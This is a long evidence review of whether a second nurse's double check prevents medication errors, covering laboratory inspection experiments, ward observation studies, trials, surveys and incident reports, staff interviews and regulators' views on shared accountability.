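Cymek ran two experiments to see which of these effects appears when one person inspects something after another. Participants searched 320 images that imitated mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. They looked for letter Es hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs, and only one image in ten contained an E. The images were slightly blurred until the participant moved a sharpening tool over them, so the computer could record how much of each image people had examined and for how long. This measured effort directly, whereas effort in the nursing trial could only be inferred from the errors people found.

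In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. The inspectors couldn't see each other's marks, and the instructions said that only the team's combined result would count. The team inspectors showed no sign of loafing. Solo inspectors examined 88.6% of the image area, first inspectors 89.5%, and second inspectors 87.5%, and all three groups took about the same time.

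Solo inspectors found 39.8% of the targets. Teams caught 70.9%, counting any target that either member found, which is more than the 64.9% Cymek calculated for two independent solo inspectors. Individual team members did slightly better than solo inspectors, but the difference was not statistically significant. At the team members' own detection rates, about 50% and 46%, two independent inspectors would catch 72.6%, just above what the teams achieved. The team members' misses were therefore nearly independent, as expected when every target is the same letter and nobody sees anyone else's work, but drug errors vary far more than these targets did.

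The second experiment was closer to a primed check. Second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made, but the marks came from a script. For the first three-quarters of the images, the marks were correct and complete. Then the marks stopped, as if a reliable colleague had tired, and nine targets went unmarked.

Seeing the marks changed how people worked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their results, spent 8.9 seconds. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either. When the marks stopped, second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets, almost the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone. Teams caught 67% of the targets in that part of the experiment, close to the 70% that teams in the first experiment caught on the same images.

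The experiment is only limited evidence that hiding the first person's answer doesn't matter much, because it didn't test whether people would accept a wrong mark. The scripted partner missed targets but never marked a harmless letter as one. In the insulin example, the colleague hears a wrong answer, "5 units", and has to reject it. The experiment also had only about 20 people per group, enough to detect large differences between groups but not small ones.

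Other experiments suggest that loafing depends on how reliable the colleague seems. In one experiment that Cymek describes, people checked documents that someone else had already reviewed. When the first reviewer was highly reliable, the second spent less time and missed more errors, but this didn't happen when the first reviewer was less reliable. In another experiment, people looked for cracks in ultrasound images of a copper component, and some were told that their partner was highly experienced. They did not search any worse than the others, probably because they could see that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws.

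Workload may matter too. In a simulated chemical plant, participants checked product quality while doing two other tasks. Those who saw a highly reliable partner's ratings did substantially less checking themselves, whereas second inspectors in the mammogram experiment, who had no other tasks, showed no clear reduction. When participants couldn't see their partner's ratings, they didn't reduce their effort, whether they checked first or second. Pairs found more defects than people working alone, both with and without access to the partner's ratings.

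A ward nurse usually has other patients to look after and knows the colleague whose work needs checking, so the chemical plant is probably the better comparison. Still, the early-career nurses in the 2026 trial did worse as first checkers in a check that was supposed to be independent, which doesn't fit the laboratory pattern. Seniority may explain this, because Cymek's inspectors worked with strangers and had no more expertise than their partners, whereas a junior nurse may well assume that the other nurse knows better.

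Individual feedback is the best-supported remedy. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of watching an automated system found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, but the difference disappeared when they expected feedback on their own performance. Most double checks don't provide individual feedback. For example, when two nurses sign the same record and an error gets through, nobody can tell whether one of them looked less carefully.

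### Double checks outside hospitals

Hospitals often justify double checks by pointing to industries such as aviation. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) searched six databases for quantitative evidence from outside healthcare and found nine studies. Two were on aviation, three were on chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine studies.

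This is very little evidence for a practice that is decades old, and it gives hospitals little reason to cite other industries as proof that a second person works. It is weaker support for concluding that a second person adds nothing, because most of the studies were only of fair quality and a small experiment can easily miss a real improvement. Studies also differ in what they compare. Each member of a pair may find no more errors than a person working alone, but the two together may still find more because they don't miss exactly the same ones.

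In both of Cymek's experiments, which appeared after the review, teams clearly outperformed individuals. The earlier aviation studies that Cymek discusses found no advantage for pairs who watched an autopilot at the same time. Inspecting something one after the other may work better than watching it together, since each person has a complete job to do. That would also fit Harris and Chaney's factory experiment, in which repeat inspections found more defects.

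Some of the same researchers have since tested whether two people should check independently or together. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 participants worked in pairs on a 32-minute simulation in which they had to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked collaboratively. This comparison supports independence more directly than White's reordered checklist or Cymek's visible marks could. Since everyone worked in a pair, however, the study does not show whether either arrangement is better than one person checking alone.

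The rail experiment also compared two kinds of checking. In matching tasks, participants compared one piece of information with another, while in what the researchers call "critical analysis and assimilation" tasks, they had to combine information and reason about it. Participants were more accurate at matching. The same difference was extreme among White's nurses, who caught most of the wrong pump settings and none of the bad clinical decisions. A second person who repeats the comparison is therefore adding a check where people are already most accurate.

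Interruptions had no measurable effect on the rail task. This is slightly surprising, because ISMP lists distractions and interruptions among the common reasons double checks fail, and recommends that staff avoid unrelated conversation while checking. A half-hour laboratory task may be too short and simple to show the problem. After an interruption, participants only have to return to the screen, whereas a nurse may be called to another patient and come back ten minutes later.

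### How simulated errors differ from real ones

In a simulation, a single nurse and a pair face comparable errors. This is hard to arrange on a ward, where nurses may save the second check for the most dangerous drugs. These experiments are a fairly good test of whether a second person can catch errors that one person misses, but it is harder to predict from them how many errors a hospital would catch by adding a second person.

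Errors are much more common in simulations than in practice. The 2026 trial had about 55 chances to detect an error for every 100 doses, and nurses caught about 40 of them. By contrast, the Swiss nurses whom Pfeiffer and colleagues observed found an inconsistency in only about 3 of every 100 double checks. This difference matters because people are worse at finding things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A nurse who hasn't found an error for a month may check the next syringe less carefully than one who has found two in the last half hour. Breast cancer screening is an extreme case, with 3 to 5 cancers in every 1,000 examinations.

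This could raise or lower the value of a second checker. If the first nurse misses more errors, more are left for the second to catch. But the same boredom affects the second nurse, and a shared reason for missing errors makes the two checks less independent.

Researchers also usually plant the errors in work that the checker didn't do. ISMP notes that practitioners are clearly better at finding other people's mistakes than their own. On a ward, a nurse who checks alone often has to catch their own mistake, such as drawing up the wrong volume. Simulations may therefore make single checks look better than they are and understate how much a colleague helps catch errors the nurse made.

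Participants know they are being watched, which probably has the opposite effect. In White's laboratory, two observers recorded what each nurse detected. In a hospital, a second check might consist of a glance and a signature, but few people would do that in front of a researcher. If a hospital compares its real single checks with the double checks nurses perform in a two-hour trial, it will overestimate the benefit of double checking.

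The detection rate also depends on which errors a trial includes. A trial with many wrong vials would produce a high rate, and one with many clinical decision errors would produce a very low one. A detection rate of 77.7% therefore reflects the errors in the trial as much as the nurses' performance, and a hospital with different errors should expect a different rate. None of these experiments can measure harm, because they involved no real patients.

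Airport security partly solves the problem of rare errors by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage, so screeners see apparent threats more often and keep looking for them. Hospitals can't safely plant errors in real patients' syringes, and White's team ruled out a live experiment for ethical reasons. On the wards, researchers have to watch nurses give real doses and look for errors that the checks missed.

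## Observation of double checks on hospital wards

In the most informative study of this kind, Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients. Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020), a column for hospital safety staff, is mainly about this study.

Seven observers, all qualified in nursing or pharmacy, each shadowed one nurse at a time. They recorded what the nurse gave, how, and whether a colleague checked it, but they had no access to the patients' charts. A reviewer later compared their records with the charts to find medication administration errors, excluding timing errors. The reviewer didn't know which doses a second nurse had checked, so the reviewer's opinion of double checks couldn't affect the count.

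Hospital policy required two nurses to check most drugs independently. A check was usually optional for the rest, which were mainly lower-risk drugs such as vitamins, creams, inhaled drugs and oral antibiotics. Of the 3,563 doses that required a check, 36 (1.0%) received an independent one and 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed one. The other 231 (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none.

| | Check required | Check optional |
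|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a complete double check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without a check | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for any error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |
| Odds ratio for greater potential severity | 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15) | 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99) |

The odds ratio for any error compares the odds that a dose contained at least one error with and without a check, adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances. A value below 1 means the odds were lower with a check. The ratio can differ from a comparison of the raw error counts because it is adjusted and because one dose can contain several errors.

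The researchers detected no benefit from double checking where policy required it. They later wrote in Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that large studies had "confirmed the absence of any safety benefit" from double checking as nurses actually do it. That claim is too strong, because only 231 doses went without a full check and the interval runs from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher.

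The result does make a large benefit unlikely. In the 2026 simulation trial, pairs of nurses checking independently let through about a third fewer errors than nurses working alone. If half of the singly checked doses in Sydney contained an error, cutting that share by a third would give an odds ratio of 0.5, well outside the interval.

The results could still understate a real benefit of double checks. Zhao and colleagues cite interviews in which nurses described skipping checks when the risk seemed low, which would make the unchecked doses safer from the start. The Sydney researchers also counted an incomplete check as no check, even though a colleague had looked at part of the work. And some errors may have been outside the check's scope. The policy required the second nurse to verify the order, the dose for the patient's weight, the time of the last dose, the drug, the calculation, the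 preparation and the patient's identity. It didn't mention infusion rates, but the reviewer counted wrong rates as errors.

### Why the Sydney result leaves independent checks untested

Only 43 of the 5,140 doses received an independent check, whether required or optional. The researchers therefore analysed independent and primed checks together, so the result is almost entirely about primed ones. A separate estimate for independent checks would have been too imprecise to be useful. If half of the 36 required ones had ended in an error, the 95% interval for the true share would have run from about 34% to 66%.

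The Sydney policy set out the steps in a flow chart and told nurses not to share details of the drug before or during the check. Vague rules were therefore not the obvious cause, as they might be in the English trusts whose policies ask for independence without explaining it. But the Sydney policy also told the second nurse to check in the first nurse's presence, which makes it harder to avoid hints.

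The observers also used a strict definition, classing a check as primed if one nurse gave the other information at any step. This put a nurse who heard the drug's name but worked out the dose alone in the same group as one who heard "5 units" and nodded. If only the first kind of check catches errors, an average of the two would hide the difference. The researchers had no data on how much priming took place.

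A manager deciding whether to require independent checks needs to know what nurses will do once the rule exists. In Sydney, nurses under this rule did primed checks more than nine times out of ten. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about the policy, but it provides very little evidence about the independent checks the policy required.

Patient Safety Solutions objects that few hospitals require double checks for so many drugs. When 69% of doses need a second nurse, the check probably becomes perfunctory, and nurses might take it more seriously if it applied only to a few dangerous drugs. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with the Sydney data.

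### When nurses chose to check

Nurses chose a double check for 416 of the 1,577 doses where policy didn't require one, and the double-checked doses had fewer errors. All but seven of these checks were primed. One explanation is that nurses know when a check will help. They may ask a colleague when they're unsure about a dose, which gives the colleague a real question to answer.

Several details support this. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, which suggests they asked when they were unsure. In Douglass and colleagues' simulation, four of the 22 pairs assigned to single checking double-checked anyway. The benefit in Sydney also came from fewer dose errors, which a colleague can often catch by redoing a calculation. Dose errors occurred at a rate of 17.3 per 100 doses with a check and 29.0 without. Other errors were slightly more common with a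 check, at roughly 12 per 100 compared with 8.

The other explanation is that the doses and nurses differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Nurses were more likely to choose a check when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague probably also has time to read the label properly. The analysis adjusted for multitasking, experience, the route of the drug and the time of day. It couldn't adjust for how conscientious a nurse was or how hard a dose was to prepare.

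These unmeasured differences could make checks look more or less effective than they are. If careful nurses ask for more checks, some of the apparent benefit comes from their care. If nurses ask for checks on the hardest doses, which would have had more errors than average without a check, the true benefit is larger than it looks. Nurses may also have requested some checks without judging whether the dose needed one, since those who prepare several drugs together may have a colleague check the whole tray.

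Primed checks may instead help a little with every drug, whether the check is required or optional. Chance could easily explain the difference between the odds ratios for required checks (0.89) and optional checks (0.71), since a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.3. The study is therefore weak evidence that optional checks work better than required ones. A trial could test this by randomly assigning wards to required checks, checks on request or no routine checks.

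### An intensive care unit that dropped the requirement

A hospital can learn more about a rule's effect by removing the rule than by comparing nurses who follow it with those who don't. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) examines a 24-bed unit in Michigan that stopped requiring independent double checks for high-alert medications. The unit kept the requirement for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition, which followed a different process.

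The researchers examined 37,968 doses given to 4,417 patients over 40 months. Reported medication events, mortality and length of stay did not differ significantly between the double-check and single-check periods.

*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021), an earlier article by the team, describes how the change came about. Over five years, the hospital had run at least four projects to make nurses follow the double-check procedure, but error rates had not changed appreciably. After another error in 2019, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people interact with their work) led a review. The team concluded that a second checker could make the first nurse less careful, and decided to try single checks.

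In the first year, the error rate for the affected drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78%, and the article called single checking safer. The longer analysis found no significant difference, so it doesn't support that claim. This result could mean that the second nurse added nothing, or that nurses working alone took more care and so made up for the errors a colleague used to catch.

Reported events are a poor measure of errors, because somebody has to notice each mistake and take the time to report it. The observers in Sydney counted about 60 times as many errors per 100 doses as the 1.21 reported in Michigan. The hospitals, drugs and definitions differed, but the method of counting must explain much of a gap that large.

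Undercounting may be worse after the change to single checking, because there is no second nurse to witness an error. If a nurse working alone draws up the wrong dose and doesn't notice, nobody files a report, so real errors could rise while reported ones stay level. At a Singapore cancer centre that made a similar change, 9 of the 24 single-checking nurses surveyed agreed that an error would more easily go unnoticed.

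The planned English study of withdrawing routine double checks should avoid this problem. According to its entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, observers will watch nurses give medicines before and after the change.

Mortality and length of stay can be measured without relying on error reports, but they are insensitive to the effect of double checks. A child's illness affects both far more than an occasional drug error does, so a check could prevent several serious overdoses a year without visibly changing either.

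Barcode scanning may also explain why the second nurse made so little difference. Nurses on the unit scanned the drug before giving it, and under the old rule the computer then locked until a colleague signed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) suggests that the scanner was already doing the equivalent of a double check and that computers were doing the dose calculations. Pfeiffer and colleagues' definition of a double check allows a machine to perform one of the comparisons. By that definition, the unit may never have gone down to a single check, because one nurse and the scanner still checked the drug after the rule changed.

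A small American study had similar results. Koyama and colleagues report that Cochran and colleagues observed drug preparation and administration in 12 rural hospitals. With barcode scanning, 4 of 12 errors reached patients, compared with 16 of 23 with single checks and 9 of 10 with double checks. The numbers are very small, the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and Koyama and colleagues rated the study as poor.

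A scan, like any other comparison with the order, can't detect a mistake in the order itself. Patient Safety Solutions describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The nurse scanned the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer confirmed that both matched the order. The nurse thought the dose looked strange only after giving the injection, and a blood test confirmed low blood sugar. Entering a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms causes a similar error, because the computer correctly calculates a dose for a child more than twice as heavy.

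The Michigan result is therefore a reasonable guide for a unit with scanners and computer-calculated doses, but it is much less useful for a ward where the second nurse's check is the only safeguard against giving a patient the wrong vial.

### Older trials and a change of policy in Singapore

*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found only one randomised trial on real wards, which Kruse and colleagues ran in 1992 in an Australian unit for elderly patients. For ordinary oral, inhaled or topical drugs, one ward used two nurses for 23 weeks and then one for 23 weeks, another did the reverse, and a third used two throughout.

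Over 129,234 doses, the researchers recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse (interval 2.45 to 3.51) and 2.12 with two (1.69 to 2.55), a 29% lower rate. This is the best evidence from a ward that a compulsory second check prevents errors. Both this study and the Sydney study concern mostly lower-risk drugs, but the Australian nurses in 1992 had no choice about the check, which makes it a little less likely that the Sydney result for optional checks was due to nurses' judgement.

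But the trial has serious weaknesses. The researchers found errors through charts and incident reports, so they will have missed many. Error rates fell on all three wards during the study, perhaps because staff knew they were taking part. Koyama and colleagues also note that the analysis treated the doses as unrelated, although the same nurses gave many of them. For that reason, and because the trial randomised only three wards, the published intervals are too narrow.

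In a later trial of insulin injections, Modic and colleagues randomly assigned five hospital units to double checks or to the usual policy and followed 5,238 injections. Double checks appeared to reduce the odds of an error by 28%, with an interval of 19% to 36%. After the researchers accounted for repeated injections by the same nurse, the estimated reduction fell to 15%, with an interval from a 41% reduction to a 21% increase. Even that estimate probably overstates the benefit of double checks, because staff in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors in the other group.

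The most favourable ward result comes from Finland, where Härkänen and colleagues (2015) observed 1,058 doses on adult wards and compared them with patients' records. Nurses double-checked 81% of the doses, and those doses had 56% lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72). Koyama and colleagues rated the study as good and described its double checks as independent, though Westbrook and colleagues say the Finnish researchers never defined the term.

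The Finnish study included only 32 nurses and did not assign them to check or skip checks. If a few hurried nurses skipped checks and also made more mistakes, checking would look very effective. The researchers adjusted for other factors, but the insulin trial shows how easily differences between individual nurses can produce a striking result. The gap between Finland's 0.44 and Sydney's 0.89 could also be real, perhaps because the Finnish checks were more independent or were easier to do well with adult doses.

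Chua, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Medication Safety*, report that nurses at the National Cancer Centre Singapore had double-checked chemotherapy with a checklist since 2005. Auditors described the procedure as a "ritualistic chant". The centre then required independent checks, but nurses ticked the boxes without looking closely at the drugs, and errors continued, mostly among senior staff.

In July 2011 the centre exempted nurses from the requirement if they had finished six months' probation, passed an assessment in chemotherapy, shown that they could work independently and gone six months without a medication error. These nurses could still ask a colleague to check an unfamiliar drug. Errors then fell significantly relative to the number of patients.

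This is weak evidence that single checks caused the improvement. Incident reports and audits recorded only six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. The centre also let only its more reliable nurses work alone. The Singapore experience does show that a hospital can decide who needs a second checker as well as which drugs need one.

### What the second nurse's time costs

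In Sydney, each double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes (7.9 for intravenous drugs and 5.5 for others), excluding the time spent finding that nurse. At about 1,800 doses a day, the researchers estimated that required checks used 133 hours of nursing time daily and cost A$2.7 million a year.

In Michigan, a double check took 9.7 minutes and a single check took 1.94. In an earlier timing exercise on the same unit, nurses took an average of 7.5 minutes just to find a colleague, and once took 32. Meanwhile, the patient waited for the drug and the nurse couldn't use the locked computer. Konwinski and colleagues estimate that the change saved about five hours of nursing time a day when the unit was half full.

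In the 1992 trial, Kruse and colleagues calculated that single checks would save 17.1 nursing hours per 1,000 doses, or about a minute per dose. The equivalent figure in Sydney was 107 hours. Children's doses are more complicated, and newer computer systems require both nurses to log in, which takes longer than signing a paper chart.

Dividing nursing time by the number of errors prevented gives some idea of whether the time is well spent. In the 1992 trial, using two nurses prevented 0.86 recorded errors per 1,000 doses, or about 20 hours of nursing time per prevented error. If the optional checks in Sydney caused the difference in errors, each prevented error took a little over an hour, assuming 5.5 minutes per check. But the Sydney observers counted many more errors, most of which would probably never have appeared in an incident report. The time per prevented error is hard to interpret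 without knowing how serious the errors were.

### The dispute over Koyama's review

Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors or harm. Their review covered the older trials, Douglass and colleagues' simulation, the Finnish study and the rural hospitals, but not the Sydney, Michigan or Singapore studies. There were few good studies and no data on harm, and five of the 13 studies relied at least partly on staff to report errors.

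ISMP replied within weeks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It pointed out that six of the 13 studies measured only whether staff carried out the checks, not whether the checks worked. It argued that the other seven all found fewer errors with double checks.

The point about the six studies is correct and important, because studies that never tested a procedure aren't evidence against it. The claim about the other seven is less well supported. Koyama and colleagues report that in the rural hospitals, a larger share of errors reached patients with double checks than with single checks. Another of the seven, a small Australian study, reported nine errors. Koyama and colleagues attribute four of them to the double-check period and five to the single-check period, but Alsulami and colleagues give the figures the other way round. Either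 way, a difference of one error wouldn't mean much.

The two sides also interpret the same simulation differently. ISMP counts Douglass and colleagues' trial as a success because nurses who double-checked caught both planted errors more often. Koyama and colleagues report no significant association because the results were too imprecise. The odds ratio for the dosing error was 5.0, with an interval from 0.9 to almost 28. The trial's two groups of nurses also handled different drugs, insulin with a double check and the sedative midazolam without, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whether or not a double check is required.

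Their disagreement about harm matters more for policy. Koyama and colleagues note that only about 1% to 4% of administration errors injure anyone, so even a large drop in errors might prevent few injuries. ISMP replies that it recommends double checks only for selected high-alert medications, where errors are much more likely to be catastrophic.

The 1992 figures imply that if 4% of the prevented errors would have caused harm, two nurses would prevent one injury in about 29,000 doses, which would take roughly 500 nursing hours. If half would have caused harm, preventing one injury would take about 40 hours. So ISMP could be right about intravenous insulin even if Koyama and colleagues are right about most drugs.

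ISMP's case then depends on whether double checks catch errors with those dangerous drugs on real wards. The insulin trial, the Michigan unit and the Singapore centre come closest to testing this. None showed that a second nurse prevented errors, but all three counted errors at least partly from staff reports.

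## Interviews, surveys and incident reports on who takes responsibility

Ward studies count the wrong doses that get past two nurses, but they don't show whether either nurse took less care because the other was there, or whom the hospital blamed afterwards. To look into this, Armitage reviewed 991 drug error reports at an acute hospital in northern England, then interviewed 40 health professionals about drug errors. Thirty-four of them talked at length about double checking.

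The reports described errors that happened despite a double check, and the hospital did not appear to investigate how the check had failed. The interviewees thought staff carried out double checks inconsistently. The problems they described fell into four categories: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

### How each problem lets an error through

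A junior nurse checking a syringe prepared by a senior colleague may defer to the colleague's authority. If the scale seems to show 50 units instead of 5, she may remember that the colleague has done this thousands of times, assume she has misread it, and sign. Such deference can also stop a check from happening. Zhao and colleagues describe interviews at a New Zealand children's hospital in which junior nurses hesitated to ask senior nurses for a check because they worried about annoying them or seeming to question their expertise.

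Reduced responsibility is harder to observe, since few people admit to being careless. *Hospital-Based Views and Practices Related to Incident Reporting and Patient Safety* (Hewitt, 2015) reports interviews with 85 staff at a teaching hospital in Ontario. One doctor said that doctors double-check their own orders but know that mistakes will happen, and "hopefully somebody else will catch them before they reach the patient." This doctor relies on other people but doesn't say that this makes anyone less careful. Hewitt compares such remarks with the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's account of busy workplaces, where each person saves time by trusting that the others will be thorough. If everybody does this, an error can get through without anyone doing anything unusual.

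The clearest example of automatic processing comes from radiotherapy. *Involuntary automaticity* (Toft and Gooderham, 2009) describes a patient whose treatment required a wedge, a device that weakens part of the radiation beam. Nobody had entered the wedge into the computer that controlled the machine. At each session, two radiographers read the settings aloud, and the screen showed "OUT" where it should have shown "IN". Twelve radiographers, working in changing pairs, missed the error at 14 of the 15 planned treatments. The patient received 2.5 times the prescribed total dose.

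The 14 pairs are very unlikely to have missed the word independently. Even if each pair had only a 50% chance of noticing it, 14 misses in a row would happen about once in 16,000 cases. Something the pairs shared, such as the routine of reading the list aloud or the knowledge that earlier sessions had gone ahead, probably made the word easy to overlook. Using different pairs therefore did little to make the checks independent.

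Lack of time came up often in Ontario, where nurses had to find two colleagues to co-sign syringes of breast milk. One nursing manager described nurses who were too busy to stop. They read out the names of two babies, promised to sign in a minute, and then gave one baby what was meant for the other. A pharmacy worker who had set aside whole days for checking still missed an error after colleagues interrupted every five minutes for half an hour.

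Of the problems Armitage identifies, only deference and reduced responsibility depend on having a second person. Dropping the second check would remove those two and save the time spent looking for a colleague, but a nurse who checks alone can still work on autopilot or run out of time.

### Why error reports can't show how many errors a check stops

Staff mostly report errors that reach patients. In Hewitt's interviews, a pharmacy worker said nobody would report a mistake found by a second check, because the medicine "hasn't left the department". A nursing manager would not report a wrong prescription that a double check had caught, reasoning that no mistake had occurred yet.

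Incident reports can't be used to calculate the share of errors that checkers catch. Suppose staff make 100 errors in a month, checkers catch 80, and staff report half of the 20 that get through. The hospital has 10 reports, all of them about checks that failed. If checkers catch only 40 of 100 errors the next month, and staff report one in six of the 60 that get through, the hospital again has 10 reports, even though the check was half as effective.

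Reports are also an unreliable guide to why an error happened. In *Reporting drug errors in a British Acute Hospital Trust*, Armitage, Newell and Wright (2007) found that reports were often superficial and that professions differed in how much they reported and how readily they singled out individuals. In *Improving the quality of drug error reporting* (2010), they add that staff rarely received feedback and that some feared reporting would lead to individual blame. A nurse who thinks a report will be used against a colleague may well leave out that the colleague only glanced at the syringe.

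According to Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Interruptions at the Workplace*, Armitage's 40 interviewees were volunteers, who may have had stronger views about drug errors than their colleagues. The interviews are good evidence that these four problems occur, but they can't show how common each one is.

### What staff think a double check is

Staff in Ontario trusted double checks a great deal. One nursing manager said that everything was always double-checked and added, "So I'd say we're pretty safe." Some staff responded to doubts about a check by adding another one. One doctor thought two checks were often not enough and suggested three or four.

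Staff did not all mean the same thing by "double-checking". The doctor who spoke of double-checking orders meant doctors checking their own work. Most nurses meant a second nurse looking for mistakes. Another nurse also used the term for telling a colleague what she planned to do and asking whether there was a better way. In *Double checking: a second look*, Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2015) list this inconsistency among the weaknesses of the practice, but they think asking for advice deserves encouragement.

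Schwappach and colleagues asked about responsibility more directly in their survey, which 274 of the 389 oncology nurses in three Swiss hospitals answered. Of those who answered, 49% agreed that a double check shares responsibility, but the survey doesn't show how many thought this was the purpose of the check. When asked about the primary purpose, 61% agreed that it was to prevent errors in preparing drugs, and 51% agreed that it was to detect prescribing errors (nurses could agree with both).

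In the survey, 95% of the nurses said double checks reassured them, which is a real benefit for people who handle highly toxic drugs every day. The risk is that nurses feel reassured by a check that isn't working. Of the nurses surveyed, 28% said double checks were often a superficial routine, 45% said two people sometimes made the same mistake, and 18% said the check gave a false sense of safety. Yet 80% thought dropping the check would considerably increase the threat to patients. Nurses who saw more limitations had only slightly less faith in the check.

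Most of the nurses (66%) said they were particularly vigilant when a drug required a double check, because it must be dangerous, and 87% said the check brought a final moment of silence and concentration. A double-check rule can therefore warn nurses that a drug is dangerous. This effect is missing from the loafing account, in which nurses become less alert because they are reassured that a colleague will check. A hospital could perhaps get some of the benefit without a second nurse by marking the drug as dangerous.

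These answers are reliable only if the nurses could judge their own attention accurately. Of the nurses, 95% said they noticed when they were inattentive, and 83% were confident that they detected every important inconsistency. The radiographers in Toft and Gooderham's example presumably also thought they were paying attention. While 15% of the nurses said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, 30% said some of their colleagues did. Both figures could be accurate if many nurses had the same few colleagues in mind, but people also generally see other people's faults more easily than their own.

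Nurses' trust in double checks may also come partly from habit. Schwappach and colleagues cite a study by O'Connell and colleagues of nurses who strongly opposed single checking before their hospital introduced it. A year and a half later, the nurses welcomed it and said they felt more confident and more accountable for the drugs they gave. This suggests that nurses can do without the reassurance of a second check, though it doesn't show that they made fewer errors.

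### Why nurses skip checks or do them together

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies, ten on what affects whether nurses carry out double checks and four on attempts to improve compliance. Nurses skipped checks mainly for practical reasons. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% blamed interruptions, 83% blamed staff shortages and workload, and 65% said a second nurse was often unavailable. Newly qualified Australian nurses double-checked 97% of the relevant drugs in the medication room, where colleagues were already present, but only 80% at the bedside.

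Trust between colleagues also led nurses to skip checks, although a good colleague can still misread a label. In focus groups at an Australian children's hospital, nurses said they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurses involved. They also said new nurses followed the example of senior nurses who skipped checks.

Other studies help explain why so many checks are primed. The New Zealand nurses weren't sure what "independent" meant, and medication rooms were too crowded and noisy for two people to work separately. At the British hospital, observers found that nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time, but calculated the dose independently less than a third of the time. An independent calculation takes longer than agreeing with a colleague's answer, so it's an obvious step to skip when the ward is busy.

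The four attempts to improve compliance had very different results:

| Setting | What the hospital did | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rehabilitation units | Staff education, posters and stickers for the second nurse to sign | 35% | 72% |
| American children's imaging service | Reminders, regular feedback and a check built into the pause before a procedure | 0% | 90% |
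| Chinese hospital | Compulsory independent checks, barcode scanning and audits | Not reported | 100% |
| Malaysian neonatal unit | Lectures, posters, feedback and a written procedure | 79% | 5% |

The American rehabilitation units counted signatures on patients' charts, and the Chinese figure comes from inspections and nursing records, so both may overstate how many checks really took place. In Malaysia, observers covertly watched whether a second person checked nurses' drug calculations. The rate there fell to 5% mainly because too few colleagues were available and nurses were reluctant to interrupt those who were busy, problems that lectures and posters could do little to fix.

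The imaging service succeeded most convincingly because it moved the check to a moment when the team had already stopped work. Staff also recorded four pump-programming errors that the check caught before the drug reached a patient. Most hospitals don't keep such a record, although even this one doesn't give a detection rate.

### How the law and regulators treat the second person

A professional regulator may hold both people involved in a check accountable, even though nurses may feel that two signatures halve the responsibility. Giltrow (2004), in *Who is accountable and responsible for supplying dispensed medicines*, explained how this worked for British pharmacists at the time. In the case that prompted the article, one pharmacist put medicines labelled with the wrong patient's name into a bag. The next day, another pharmacist handed over the bag without checking it, believing he had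 no responsibility for medicines a colleague had already checked. The regulator disagreed and sent him an advisory letter. It took a harsher view of the first pharmacist, who had a recent history of errors.

Giltrow then considered a case in which two pharmacists miss an overdose in a prescription, one when reviewing it and the other when handing over the medicine. If the second pharmacist has the prescription in front of them, both are likely to be accountable. Written procedures that assign the review to the first pharmacist may reduce the second pharmacist's share of the accountability. If those procedures are in place and the second pharmacist has no access to the prescription, that pharmacist can argue that they were entitled to rely on their colleague.

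This is fair to the pharmacist, who can't check a document they don't have. But it also puts a pharmacist who sees less in a safer position with the regulator, even though the patient would be better off if the second pharmacist could read the prescription. A hospital that writes its procedures mainly to make responsibility clear could end up with a weaker check.

Toft and Gooderham asked whether someone who checks automatically deserves blame. In what they call "involuntary automaticity", people who repeat the same spoken check under heavy workload, time pressure and stress believe they are concentrating but give each item only superficial attention. Unlike loafing, this can happen without a partner to rely on, and the checker isn't aware of making less effort.

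They propose that staff should be able to use this as a defence against a negligence claim if they had warned managers that working conditions could cause it and the managers had done nothing. The managers would then be at fault for knowingly accepting the risk. In English civil law, the defence would often make little practical difference to the nurse, because the National Health Service has paid for its employees' clinical negligence since 1990 and patients don't usually sue individual staff.

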